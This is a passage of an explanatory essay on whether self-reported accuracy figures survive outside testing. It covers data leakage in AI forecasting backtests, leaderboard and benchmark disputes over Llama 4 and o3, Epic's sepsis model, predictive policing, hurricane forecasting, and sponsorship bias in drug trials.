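If a model without leaked information gives 90% to an event that then happens, its squared error is only 0.01, so a leak can reduce the error by at most 0.01. Leaks therefore matter most on questions whose outcomes surprised forecasters. A developer that reports only the share of leaked pages leaves out which questions those pages concerned.

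Zhang and Stadie tested this by planting leaks. They trained two copies of an open model on the same text, including invented news stories about 988 forecasting questions, except that only one copy's stories gave the outcomes. A single story with the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 stories improved it by 0.063. With 64 stories, the score improved by 0.128 on the hardest fifth of the questions but by only 0.010 on the easiest fifth. The formula predicted most of these gains fairly well, though it overestimated the gain on the hardest questions. The experiment used only one base model and only true leaks, and the formula does not cover leaked information that misleads the model.

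### Two ways to measure a leak

Measuring a leak requires some information from outside the backtest. Zhang and Stadie propose two sources.

A known training cutoff can help estimate how much leakage improves a model's score. The model's general knowledge goes out of date gradually, whereas its memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff. If its score worsens slowly for months and then jumps from 0.11 to 0.16 at the cutoff, the jump of 0.05 probably comes from leakage. Statisticians call this method a regression discontinuity. It requires a reliable cutoff date and enough questions on both sides of it. It also measures leakage only near the cutoff, and events from a year earlier may have leaked more or less.

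The second is a clean control model, which cannot have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose that Larkfield's model scores 0.10 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.15 on later ones, while the control scores 0.13 and 0.16 on the same questions. The control had no leaked answers to lose, so its decline of 0.03 shows the effect of the questions' dates. The difference-in-differences method subtracts this 0.03 from the 0.05 decline of Larkfield's model. The remaining 0.02 is the estimated effect of leaks, and adding it to 0.10 gives an adjusted score of 0.12.

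The control can be a worse forecaster than the model under test, but fresh knowledge must help both equally. A weak control may benefit so little from fresh knowledge that its scores hardly change, and the auditor then mistakes the tested model's normal decline for leakage. When Zhang and Stadie used the old GPT-3.5-Turbo as the control for one model, the estimated leak rose to 0.055. With GPT-5, which they had chosen beforehand as a better match, they found no significant leak in the same model or in four others whose simple before-and-after scores had looked suspicious.

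GPT-5.5's scores jumped by 0.078 at its cutoff of December 2025, compared with forecasts that related models had made live. Compared with other companies' models, the jump was 0.034, which could be due to chance. The true effect may also be smaller than the jump. In the experiment with planted leaks, the same kind of estimate was 0.052, about twice the average gain on the questions with planted stories. This was partly because most of those stories reported that an event had not happened, so the model learned to lean towards "no", which made its later forecasts worse and the jump bigger.

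Zhang and Stadie conclude that backtests are still usable if the developer has one such reference. In practice, this depends on how large a difference the backtest needs to detect. Their tests with the matched control could reliably detect only leaks of at least 0.046 to 0.098, depending on the model. That is sensitive enough to identify a system whose skill is mostly memory, but not to determine whether an AI system or superforecasters are better when their scores are 0.003 apart.

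### FiveThirtyNine

The best-known claim from a backtest dates from September 2024, when the Center for AI Safety announced FiveThirtyNine, a "superhuman" bot that was supposed to match a crowd's accuracy. The bot used GPT-4o and a search engine with a date limit. On 177 past questions from Metaculus, the center reported 87.7% accuracy for the bot and 87.0% for the crowd.

The Brier scores were less clear. The bot's own forecasts scored 0.0999, slightly worse than the crowd's 0.0952. After Platt scaling, the correction that moves probabilities away from 50%, the bot scored 0.0934 and beat the crowd. The crowd's forecasts did not get the same correction, and FutureSearch, which itself sells AI forecasts, asked whether the bot would still have won if they had. With 177 questions, the difference of 0.0018 could easily have been luck.

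Critics soon found signs of leakage. In *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter tried an example from the center's announcement, whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024, by searching Google for pages from before October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022 but contained news from April 2024. He later confirmed that the bot's code looked for a tag showing when a page had last changed, but this helps only if the page has a correct tag.

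Danny Halawi, who had built his own forecasting system, then ran the center's code on 324 other questions that opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141. He also found that GPT-4o could name the Speaker of the House chosen at the end of October 2023, although the center had assumed a knowledge cutoff of that month. Metaculus had a question on who would become Speaker.

The developers replied that they had screened out leaks more carefully than the critics assumed. Dan Hendrycks, who leads the center, stood by the word "superhuman". The announcement says that the bot does poorly on very recent events and is not superhuman "in every possible respect".

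Halawi's result is strong evidence that the bot could not match the crowd. His questions were harder for both the bot and the crowd, and the gap of 0.054 is large. He used the bot's own search code, so any leaks in the search would have helped it again. His result is weaker evidence that leaks had produced the original score, because his questions may have been further from the model's cutoff. Zhang and Stadie later showed that forecasts get worse with distance from the cutoff even without leaks. Halawi announced the result informally, and one commenter on LessWrong wanted somebody else to repeat the test before trusting it.

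FiveThirtyNine was one of four claims from 2024 that FutureSearch criticized together:

- Halawi and colleagues' *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* was the best of the four, in FutureSearch's view. Its system scored 0.179 and the crowd 0.149, which FutureSearch considered too large a gap for the title.
- Hsieh and colleagues' *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* compared market prices from April 15, 2024 with AI forecasts made at some later date, and relied on Google's date filter to keep out the news in between.
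- Schoenegger and colleagues' *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* had only 31 questions. It counted two groups of forecasters as equally good if their Brier scores were within 0.081 of each other. The human crowd scored 0.19, so by that standard someone who always said 50%, and scored 0.25, would also have been as good as the crowd.

The first paper on ForecastBench, *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), found that language models did significantly worse than the superforecasters' median forecast. The models of 2024 were probably not close to the best humans, even if backtests suggested otherwise. Today's models are much better, so we can learn little about them from the old results.

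### Bridgewater's backtest

Bridgewater's November 2025 claim rests on a much more careful test. On 498 questions from ForecastBench's July 2024 round, its system, the AIA Forecaster, scored 0.108 and the superforecasters scored 0.111. The difference could be chance (p = 0.15). Bridgewater also applied Platt scaling to the superforecasters' forecasts as well as its own system's, as FutureSearch had asked of FiveThirtyNine. Its system stayed ahead even with the setting that most favored the superforecasters.

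To look for leaks, Alur and colleagues had a language model read the search results and flag any that contained later information. They estimated that 1.65% of all results did. They then rescored a simpler version of the system, without its final corrections. Removing every flagged result changed the score from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing the forecast with 50% on every question that had five or more flags changed it to 0.1166. The larger change, 0.0007, is only about a fifth of the system's lead over the superforecasters.

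This is reassuring, but both calculations depend on the accuracy of the flags. When people checked 502 search records by hand, they found that the language model had flagged 16 leaks and missed nine. Forecasts affected by the missed leaks still counted toward the "clean" score, and even a few could matter. If 2% of the questions would have had an error of 0.36 without a leak, and a leak pulled each of those forecasts halfway to the truth, the average score would improve by 0.0054, more than the system's whole lead of 0.0034.

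Bridgewater's report shows how an unchecked backtest can mislead. When the company ran its system with gpt-oss-120b in place of its usual model, OpenAI's o3, it scored 0.1076 on the harder question set, which would have beaten the market price's 0.1106. The company investigated, found that 17% of the news searches had leaked, affecting 57% of the questions, and called the result "a mirage". The other models had not exploited leaks nearly as well, so checking one model may reveal little about another, even when both use the same search tools.

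The report is less careful about training cutoffs, giving o3's as May 2024 in one place and October 2023 in another. Both dates are earlier than the test questions, so its conclusion may well still hold. But OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so the strict rule of using only events after a model's release would exclude every question that resolved in 2024.

The company also ran a live test in August 2025. On 64 prediction markets that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 and the market price 0.111. A test with 64 questions can reliably detect only differences of about 0.047 or more, by the formula used earlier for sample sizes, and that is about four times the difference found here. The live test therefore supports the claim that the system was competitive with the market, but it does not test the claim about superforecasters, who took no part.

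The live test also shows how hard backtests are to interpret. Without search, the system scored 0.116 on ForecastBench's 76 market questions in the backtest but 0.361 on the live markets, much worse than always saying 50%. The live questions may have been harder to answer from memory, and the model's knowledge was a year staler. Leaked outcomes in the training data could also explain part of the difference. Zhang and Stadie's proof implies that the scores cannot settle this. (Stadie was also one of the two lead authors of Bridgewater's report.)

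The backtest and the checks make it likely that Bridgewater's system was close to the superforecasters' level, but they do not show which was better.

### The case for backtests

*AI forecasting in 2026* recommends strict backtests for building a system, but not for proving that it matches superforecasters. Several developers who used them have done well in live forecasting. Lightning Rod trained a fairly small model, Foresight-32B, on past events. On Metaculus questions it had not trained on, the model did better than a much larger model without that training, scoring 0.179 against 0.211. It later came first in the sports section of a live contest, Prophet Arena. Mantic uses backtests to compare designs and has ranked high in live Metaculus tournaments, though perhaps not with the design that did best in its published backtest.

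These examples show that a strict backtest can lead to a good system, but not that one is necessary, since developers who skip backtests have also stayed competitive in Metaculus's tournaments. It is also unclear how many systems did well in a backtest and then failed live, because their developers have little reason to publicize the failures.

A backtest that leaks a little can still help a developer choose between two versions of a system if both gain equally from the leaks, because the difference between their scores is still correct. But gpt-oss-120b shows that some versions gain far more than others. A developer who keeps whichever version scores best on a leaky test may therefore keep the one that is best at finding leaks.

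A poor result in a backtest is often easier to trust than a good one. Leaked information about outcomes usually improves a score, so it is unlikely to explain why a system failed to beat its baseline. On the harder question set, Bridgewater's system scored 0.015 worse than the market price (p = 0.057). The gap could still be due to chance, but a leak would probably have made it look smaller than it was.

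## Do vendors' accuracy figures survive outside tests?

One way to measure how much self-scored figures overstate accuracy in practice is to compare them with outsiders' tests of the same products. Outsiders have tested hospital alarms, general AI models and a hurricane model, among others. When the two figures disagree, the developer may have picked a flattering result, or the tests may have covered different people, versions or settings. Only selective reporting is a reason to distrust the developer, so it's important to separate these explanations.

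### One alarm, many hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors catch it early. In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released a model that warns of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The usual measure for such a model is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

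Outside tests of the first version of Epic's sepsis model produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Andrew Wong led one of these tests, published in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2021. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) listed likely reasons why outsiders and Epic had disagreed. Two were Epic's own choices. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, although a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, and Epic had checked the model against sepsis labels that did not come from clinical criteria. The model may also have transferred poorly to new hospitals because their patient populations were different.

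Epic released a second version in 2022 and reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong and colleagues cite a video meeting with Epic staff for these figures. The researchers then followed the new version in live use at four health systems, over 227,091 hospital visits, 7,401 of which involved sepsis.

| Health system | AUROC, one score per visit | AUROC, every prediction scored | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
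|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.72 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.79 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.76 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.83 | 20% | 20% |

Epic's figure held up. The worst site was only 0.01 below Epic's range, and two were above it. At every site, the new version also beat the old one, whose AUROC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

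However, a hospital could not have learned much from the figure about what to expect. The AUROC differed by 0.03 across Epic's three sites and by 0.10 across the four sites that outsiders tested. Wong and colleagues think the model does better where more patients arrive with sepsis already developing, and worse in large referral hospitals with complicated cases. The choice of measure matters about as much as the choice of hospital. The model updates its score every 15 minutes, and counting every prediction instead of one result per visit lowers the AUROC by 0.06 to 0.14.

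The last column of the table shows a medical version of skipping hard questions. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without one. The percentages of flagged patients who had sepsis assume an alarm threshold that catches 60% of the remaining sepsis cases. Counting the excluded patients as missed lowers the share caught at Michigan to about 42%. This count is somewhat harsh, since no alarm could have given much warning for a patient who had sepsis within an hour of arriving.

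The outsiders' figures may also be too high, because the outsiders defined sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alarm can prompt a doctor to order both. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found that the rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, so the effect was probably small.

### When the designer writes the study

Psychiatric hospitals and courts use standard questionnaires and checklists to judge how likely someone is to become violent. Their designers often publish studies of how well the tools work. Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment*, collected 83 studies, covering 30,165 people, and compared those that a tool's designer had helped write with the independent ones.

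Singh, Grann and Fazel found that, among studies in peer-reviewed journals, those by a tool's designers reported better accuracy than other studies. They also found a clear lack of disclosure, so readers often could not tell that an author had designed the tool.

This evidence is unusually useful because it compares many studies of many tools that were not chosen for having failed. But the result depends on how the reviewers classified people at moderate risk. The tools sort people into low, moderate and high risk, so a yes-or-no measure of accuracy has to combine the moderate group with one of the others. When Singh, Grann and Fazel combined it with the low-risk group, they found no clear sign that designers got better results. Under two definitions of a designer, the estimated effects were 0.35 (p = 0.31) and −0.10 (p = 0.67).

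If the effect is real, it may arise because designers know their own tool best and apply it more carefully, rather than from selective reporting. Their figure would then be correct for expert users but too optimistic for an ordinary clinic. The review's data cannot distinguish this explanation from bias, because they come from different studies of different people. A better test would have designers and outsiders assess the same people.

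### A success rate without a baseline

Geolitica, called PredPol until 2021, sold police departments daily predictions of where and when crimes were most likely. The Markup's *Predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 predictions that Geolitica made for Plainfield, New Jersey, between February and December 2018 with later crime reports. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the right type, a success rate below 0.5% overall and 0.1% for burglary.

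Geolitica argued that a patrol at a predicted location would deter crime, which made its predictions difficult to test. If an officer visits and no crime occurs, the prediction may have been wrong or the patrol may have worked. The Markup's reporters therefore counted only locations that no officer had visited, as *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023) explains. They asked 38 police departments for patrol records, and only Plainfield supplied enough to use.

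With this solution, the reporters tested the weaker predictions if officers went first to the places that looked most dangerous. The reporters also had to rely on reported crimes, and police heard of less than half of violent and property crimes in 2022, according to Route Fifty's 2023 reprint of the article. But even if Plainfield's police had heard of only 40% of crimes, the success rate after adjusting for unreported crimes would still have been only about 1%.

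It is harder to say what a good success rate would have been, because a particular type of crime is rare at any one place and time, even in a dangerous neighborhood. If a location picked at random had a 0.1% chance of a matching crime, predictions that came true 0.4% of the time would be four times better than chance but still useless to an officer choosing where to go. The Markup's result is good evidence that the predictions had little practical value in Plainfield, but showing that Geolitica exaggerated would require an accuracy figure from the company for the same kind of prediction.

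### Which version took the test?

General AI models change much faster than hospital alarms, so a developer and an outsider can easily end up testing different versions. One well-documented dispute over this involves Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model, and companies care a great deal about the ranking.

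Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site had let some companies test many versions privately and publish the score of only one. The 27 private versions mentioned earlier were Meta's, tested shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on the site's image leaderboard. Google had ten private versions on the main leaderboard, and university laboratories had none.

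To see how much scores could vary by luck, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model without telling the operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four models from other companies or laboratories between them. A developer who published only the better score would have gained 17 points without improving the model. The researchers also entered two versions that differed, which scored 1059 and 1097. Some of that 38-point gap may be a real difference in quality. Users benefit when a company releases the better of two versions, so the whole gap should not count as inflation.

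The size of the effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated taking the best score from several versions, but their paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. A rebuttal, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve, so the gain depended entirely on the width the researchers had assumed. Its own simulation of 50 identical entries found negligible differences.

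By a rough calculation, the gain falls between the two sides' estimates. Each copy's score had a margin of about 21 points either way. If these are the usual 95% margins, the same arithmetic as before shows that the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 20 points too high on average. The gain would be smaller with more votes per version.

The operators first replied that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. The blogger Simon Willison found this disappointing, because a company can see its private scores before deciding what to release. In a longer reply, Arena's *Our response*, the operators said that every company may test several versions and that the bias fades quickly as new votes arrive. They promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, they would mark its score as provisional until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes.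 This reduces the bias but may not remove it. The site used to announce a score once a model had 2,000 votes, including those from private testing. If the operators pool 2,000 old votes with 2,000 fresh ones, about half of the inflation remains.

Singh and colleagues also have a stake in this. Many of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models, and they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of those models less often than competing models. They disclose this, and the experiment with identical copies does not depend on their motives.

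Llama 4 had another problem besides private testing. The votes it received were real, but they were for a different version from the one Meta released to the public. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement in which the site's operators said this version was customized to appeal to human voters and that Meta should have made this clearer. The operators added the public version as a separate entry.

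### Two scores for o3

OpenAI's o3, which Bridgewater's forecaster later used, has a similar history. When OpenAI presented the model in December 2024, it said o3 could solve 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch published its own result of about 10% on April 18, 2025, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025).

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three innocent explanations. OpenAI may have used better supporting software, let the model compute for longer, or used an earlier set of 180 problems where Epoch used 290. The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tested o3 before its release, is quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* as saying that every released version used less computing than the one it had tested.

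The difference in problems probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 solved, and 10% on 290 is 29. If the earlier problems were all still in the collection, o3 could have solved at most those 29 plus the ten that Epoch had since made public, which is 39, fewer than the 45. In that case, more computing or a stronger version of the model must account for some of the gap.

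OpenAI did not hide this. Its research chief, Mark Chen, said in December that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", and Dataconomy reports that the company's published results included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. But OpenAI emphasized the 25%, and people remembered that figure even though it described a system that customers could not use.

Epoch AI admitted in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the benchmark's problems, owned them, and had the solutions to all but a planned set of 50. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. A company with the solutions could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident.

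OpenAI has the solutions to some FrontierMath problems, but Epoch AI has held out the rest. Epoch can compare a model's scores on the two sets to check whether this access helps. Its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* (2026) made this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro. In the main collection, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the held-out ones. In a smaller, harder collection, it solved 25% and 55% respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

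These results show no sign of cheating, but the check is weak because OpenAI lacks the solutions to only 53 problems in the main collection. The 10-point difference therefore has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the data are compatible with an advantage of 20 points or with none.

Epoch's own figures were not final either. In November 2025, it raised the limit on how much text a model could read and write per problem tenfold, because models kept reaching it. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* announced corrections for errors in 42% of the problems. Scores rose across the board, but the ranking of the models stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). An outsider's figure can therefore be too low for reasons unrelated to the developer.

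### A claim that mostly held up

In June 2025, Google DeepMind's *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI* announced an AI model for hurricanes. In a backtest on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's five-day forecasts were on average 140 km closer to a storm's actual position than those of ENS, a leading physics-based system from the European weather centre ECMWF. The company also said its model predicted wind speeds better than HAFS, a specialized American model. Its evidence was a backtest it had scored itself, but it gave live forecasts to the US National Hurricane Center for the coming season.

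The center checks its own forecasts and those of many models every year. It compares them on the same storms and the same forecast times, and uses a final reconstruction of each storm's path as the truth. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, published the results for 2025. These are some of the average position errors, in nautical miles (1.85 km each):

| | DeepMind | Official forecast | European model | US global model | Number of forecasts |
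|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 3 days ahead | 66.5 | 81.4 | 102.7 | 128.6 | 103 |
| Atlantic, 5 days ahead | 173.1 | 168.5 | 174.5 | 362.3 | 59 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days ahead | 45.3 | 52.6 | 71.0 | 78.2 | 87 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days ahead | 87.3 | 111.9 | 136.1 | 159.1 | 49 |

DeepMind's model beat the center's human forecasters at most lead times, even though they could see its forecasts while writing their own. But the human forecasters avoid sudden changes that would confuse people deciding whether to evacuate, and Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) notes that this makes their forecasts somewhat less accurate.

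The figure of 140 km is harder to confirm because the European model in the table is not ENS. Averaged over both oceans, DeepMind's five-day lead was about 42 km over that European model and about 250 km over the US global model. The five-day figures are also noisy, since the center issues a forecast every six hours and many of the 59 Atlantic forecasts concern the same few storms.

Google DeepMind (2026) made a more easily checked claim in August 2026, when it wrote that its three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The official figures for 2025 support this, at least when the comparison is with the European model. In the Atlantic, the European model's two-day error was 65.2 nautical miles, almost the same as DeepMind's three-day error of 66.5. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's advantage was more than a day. Its advantage over HCCA, a weighted combination of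 several models, was closer to half a day in the Atlantic.

The claim about wind speed held up only in part. In the Atlantic, DeepMind's model was more accurate than the main version of HAFS up to four days ahead and equally accurate at five. In the eastern Pacific, it was more accurate up to three days ahead but less accurate after that. Its average error there at five days was 16.7 knots, compared with 12.0 for HAFS.

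The model has continued to do well in 2026, according to preliminary figures that James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, shared with Local 10. By September 6 its position errors were up to 30% lower than those of the official five-day forecasts, and it was about as accurate as the official forecasts on wind speed.

Franklin, Cangialosi and Martinez are also coauthors of DeepMind's scientific paper on the model, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026). So the people who checked the claim were not entirely outsiders. I would worry more about this if they had designed a new test for the model.

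 They used the center's existing method instead, and their tables include the forecasts on which DeepMind's model lost.

AI models do not always do well in routine checks. The same specialists verified the European centre's own AI model for 2025. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reported that the model forecast storm positions better than the centre's conventional model but showed essentially no skill at forecasting wind speed. Judged only on position errors, it would have seemed nearly as good as DeepMind's model.

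### How typical are these cases?

The gaps between developers' figures and later results range from nothing to more than half of the developer's figure. Epic's second model performed about as well as Epic had said. OpenAI reported 25% and the later result was 10%, apparently mostly because the company had tested a more powerful setup than the one it released. On Chatbot Arena, choosing the luckiest of many versions probably added tens of points at most. Only this last gap would exist even if the version, the users and the setting had all stayed the same.

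Outsiders tested several of these products because somebody already had doubts. The Markup had investigated Geolitica before it collected the Plainfield data. Singh and colleagues had a complaint about how Chatbot Arena treated their own model. Epic's second model received a large independent study after its first had done badly in several hospitals. Findings that a company's number was about right also probably get less attention, because they make less of a story. Failures are therefore likely to be overrepresented among the famous cases, and nobody knows how many developers' figures would prove accurate if outsiders tested a random sample.

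The hurricane verification and the review of violence-risk tools are less vulnerable to this problem. The hurricane center publishes results for every model that meets its availability rules, whether or not anyone suspects the model is bad. Singh, Grann and Fazel compared whole groups of studies. These two sources give a milder picture than the scandals do. One developer's claims largely held up, and whether designers' studies reported better results than other studies depended on how the reviewers grouped the risk levels.

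A single outside result below the developer's figure is also weak evidence of dishonesty. On the four health systems' patients, Epic's first model had an AUROC of 0.65 at its worst site and 0.84 at its best, although the same researchers used the same method at both. Depending on the site, a hospital testing the model alone could have correctly concluded that it was nearly useless there or that it worked well.

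## What do drug trials show about makers testing their own products?

Medicine has much better evidence of how much makers typically exaggerate than a handful of re-tested products can give. For decades, drug companies have tested their own products in randomized trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance so that the groups are otherwise alike. Most trial reports declare who paid, as *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains, so researchers can sort thousands of trials by sponsor and compare the results. They have published hundreds of these comparisons since the mid-1990s. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new drugs, also holds results that companies never published, and outsiders can use its files to find what is missing from the journals.

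### Sound methods, favorable results

Lundh and colleagues combined 75 of these comparisons, covering more than 8,000 trials, for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence. Their review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the sponsor's product worked (margin of error 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, we would expect about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies to do so. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion.

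Poor methods do not seem to explain the difference. The reviewers used a standard checklist that covers, for example, whether researchers assigned patients by chance and kept track of them until the end. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on nearly every item and better on blinding, which means keeping patients, staff or assessors from knowing who got which treatment. However, their conclusions matched their results less often.

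This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to judge an AI developer's report by its methods. The checklist covers how researchers ran a study, but a company can also influence the evidence by choosing what to compare beforehand or what to publish afterwards.

The pattern has continued since the review, which covered papers up to early 2015. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of trials with only industry funding favored the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably higher than they would be for trials in general, because doctors are more likely to cite a trial of a treatment that works.

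But companies may get better results because they test better drugs. A company that drops weak candidates early and pays for large trials only of the promising ones will, without any bias, get more successes than a university that tests whatever doctors already prescribe. The 1.27 therefore reflects both bias and good judgment, and separating them requires comparing trials of the same drug with different sponsors.

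### The same two drugs, different sponsors

When the drug company Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993, its main rival was Eli Lilly's Prozac. Wyeth was the sole funder of 14 trials that compared the two, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. Effexor did better in only one of three trials with other funding. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) extended this comparison to 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. It compared each drug's results only across trials that tested it against the same alternative.

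Several trials tested the antidepressant paroxetine against a placebo. In trials where paroxetine's maker was involved, 47% of patients on the drug improved substantially, compared with 31% on the placebo, a lead of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%, a lead of 2 points.

Paroxetine is an extreme case. On average, a drug's lead over the placebo, or over the weakest drug in the trial, was 0.35 standard deviations (a measure of how much results varied between groups of patients). The maker's involvement increased the lead by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the average, and raised the drug's chance of coming first in its trial by 28 percentage points.

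The effect falls to 0.10 if large trials count for more than small ones. For antipsychotics alone it is 0.09, which could be due to chance. Sponsorship raised a drug's lead by 39% of the average in comparisons between industry and independent trials, but by 83% in comparisons between trials funded by different companies. Oostrom attributes this difference to each company wanting its own drug to win. An AI developer's claim may likewise look worse than it should if a competitor checks it.

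She also looked for signs that companies had designed their trials to suit their own drugs. Differences in trial length, dose, number of patients, and the patients' age, sex and severity of illness explained about 4% of the effect. The margin of error runs from −38% to 45%, so these differences could still explain a sizable share. Companies could also have chosen favorable patients in ways that her data do not record.

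### Trials that stay in a drawer

Most of the effect seems to come from trials that companies do not publish. Oostrom had results for 77 unpublished trials. A good result made publication more likely for a sponsored drug but made little difference for a drug without a sponsor.

Her estimate of how much this matters depends on how many more trials are missing. She took 163 antidepressant trials that researchers had listed in a public registry between 2006 and 2010, and found results for only 23% of them. That suggests about four trials for each one with known results. She then added copies of the unpublished trials to her data, to stand in for those she could not see:

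| Assumption about missing trials | Share of the sponsorship effect explained |
|---|---|
| The 77 known unpublished trials are the only ones | 20% |
| Each of the 77 stands for four trials | About 50% |
| Each trial in the whole sample, published or not, stands for four | About 90% |

The last two rows assume that the hidden trials resemble the unpublished ones she could see. Nobody can check this without the hidden trials, and her margins of error are large.

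The FDA's files make such guesses unnecessary for the trials they cover. A company that wants approval for a drug must report all its mid- and late-stage trials to the agency, which also receives the plan for each trial before it starts, so the company can't hide a trial from the FDA or change what it was supposed to measure. In 2008 Erick Turner, a psychiatrist, and his colleagues compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with what medical journals had published about them. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) made the same comparison for four newer antidepressants.

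| | Older drugs (approved 1987–2002) | Newer drugs (approved 2008–2013) |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Unsuccessful trials that journals reported as unsuccessful | 4 of 37 | 7 of 15 |
| Average effect according to journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Average effect according to the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |

The effects are differences between drug and placebo in standard deviations, this time across patients, so they are not comparable with Oostrom's figures. For the older drugs, the journals made the benefit look about a third larger than it was. Ioannidis (2008), in *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, asked whether the drugs' effectiveness was "an evidence myth". The effect in the FDA's files is smaller than in the journals but well above zero, so on these figures the journals exaggerated a real benefit.

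Two of the four newer drugs account for all the remaining exaggeration. The company that developed vilazodone ran seven trials, of which two succeeded and five failed. The journals published only the two successes, so the drug's effect appeared to be 0.28 instead of 0.16. For the two most recently approved drugs, the results in the journals and the files matched almost exactly.

The exaggeration also disappears if one counts only the doses that the FDA clearly approved, with both sources giving 0.33. But Turner and colleagues point out that the FDA approves doses partly because they did well in the trials. Restricting the comparison to those doses removes many of the failures that a company would have wanted to hide. A developer would have the same problem if it approved its system for certain areas after seeing the scores, then announced its accuracy in only those areas.

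### An easy opponent

Oostrom held the comparison drug fixed to isolate the effect of sponsorship. In practice, companies choose the comparison drug, and she found that they tend to choose weaker ones, which adds to the advantage she measured. A new drug may look excellent beside an old one that few doctors would still prescribe, even if every number in the report is correct.

*Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 published trials that compared one statin, a type of cholesterol-lowering drug, with another drug. The conclusions favored the test drug in 49% of the trials and the comparison drug in 15%. The rest found the two about equal. About half of the trials disclosed industry funding, and only a fifth of those explained the sponsor's role. The imbalance doesn't prove that anyone chose a weak comparison drug, since new drugs are sometimes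 better and unfavorable trials may have gone unpublished.

A company can also choose patients on whom a competing treatment is likely to fail. In 1996 an independent review concluded that St. John's wort, an herbal remedy, worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, later backed a trial that found St. John's wort ineffective for major depression. Oostrom cites critics who said the patients were so seriously depressed that even the remedy's strongest supporters would not have expected it to work.

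In AI forecasting, the opponent is the baseline. Larkfield could compare its new system with last year's version of a competitor's system, or give the competitor's system no access to news. Choosing questions is the equivalent of choosing patients. If Larkfield's system is good at commodity prices and its competitor's is good at elections, a test with 300 questions about prices will favor Larkfield even if every score is reported correctly.

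### Changing what counts as success

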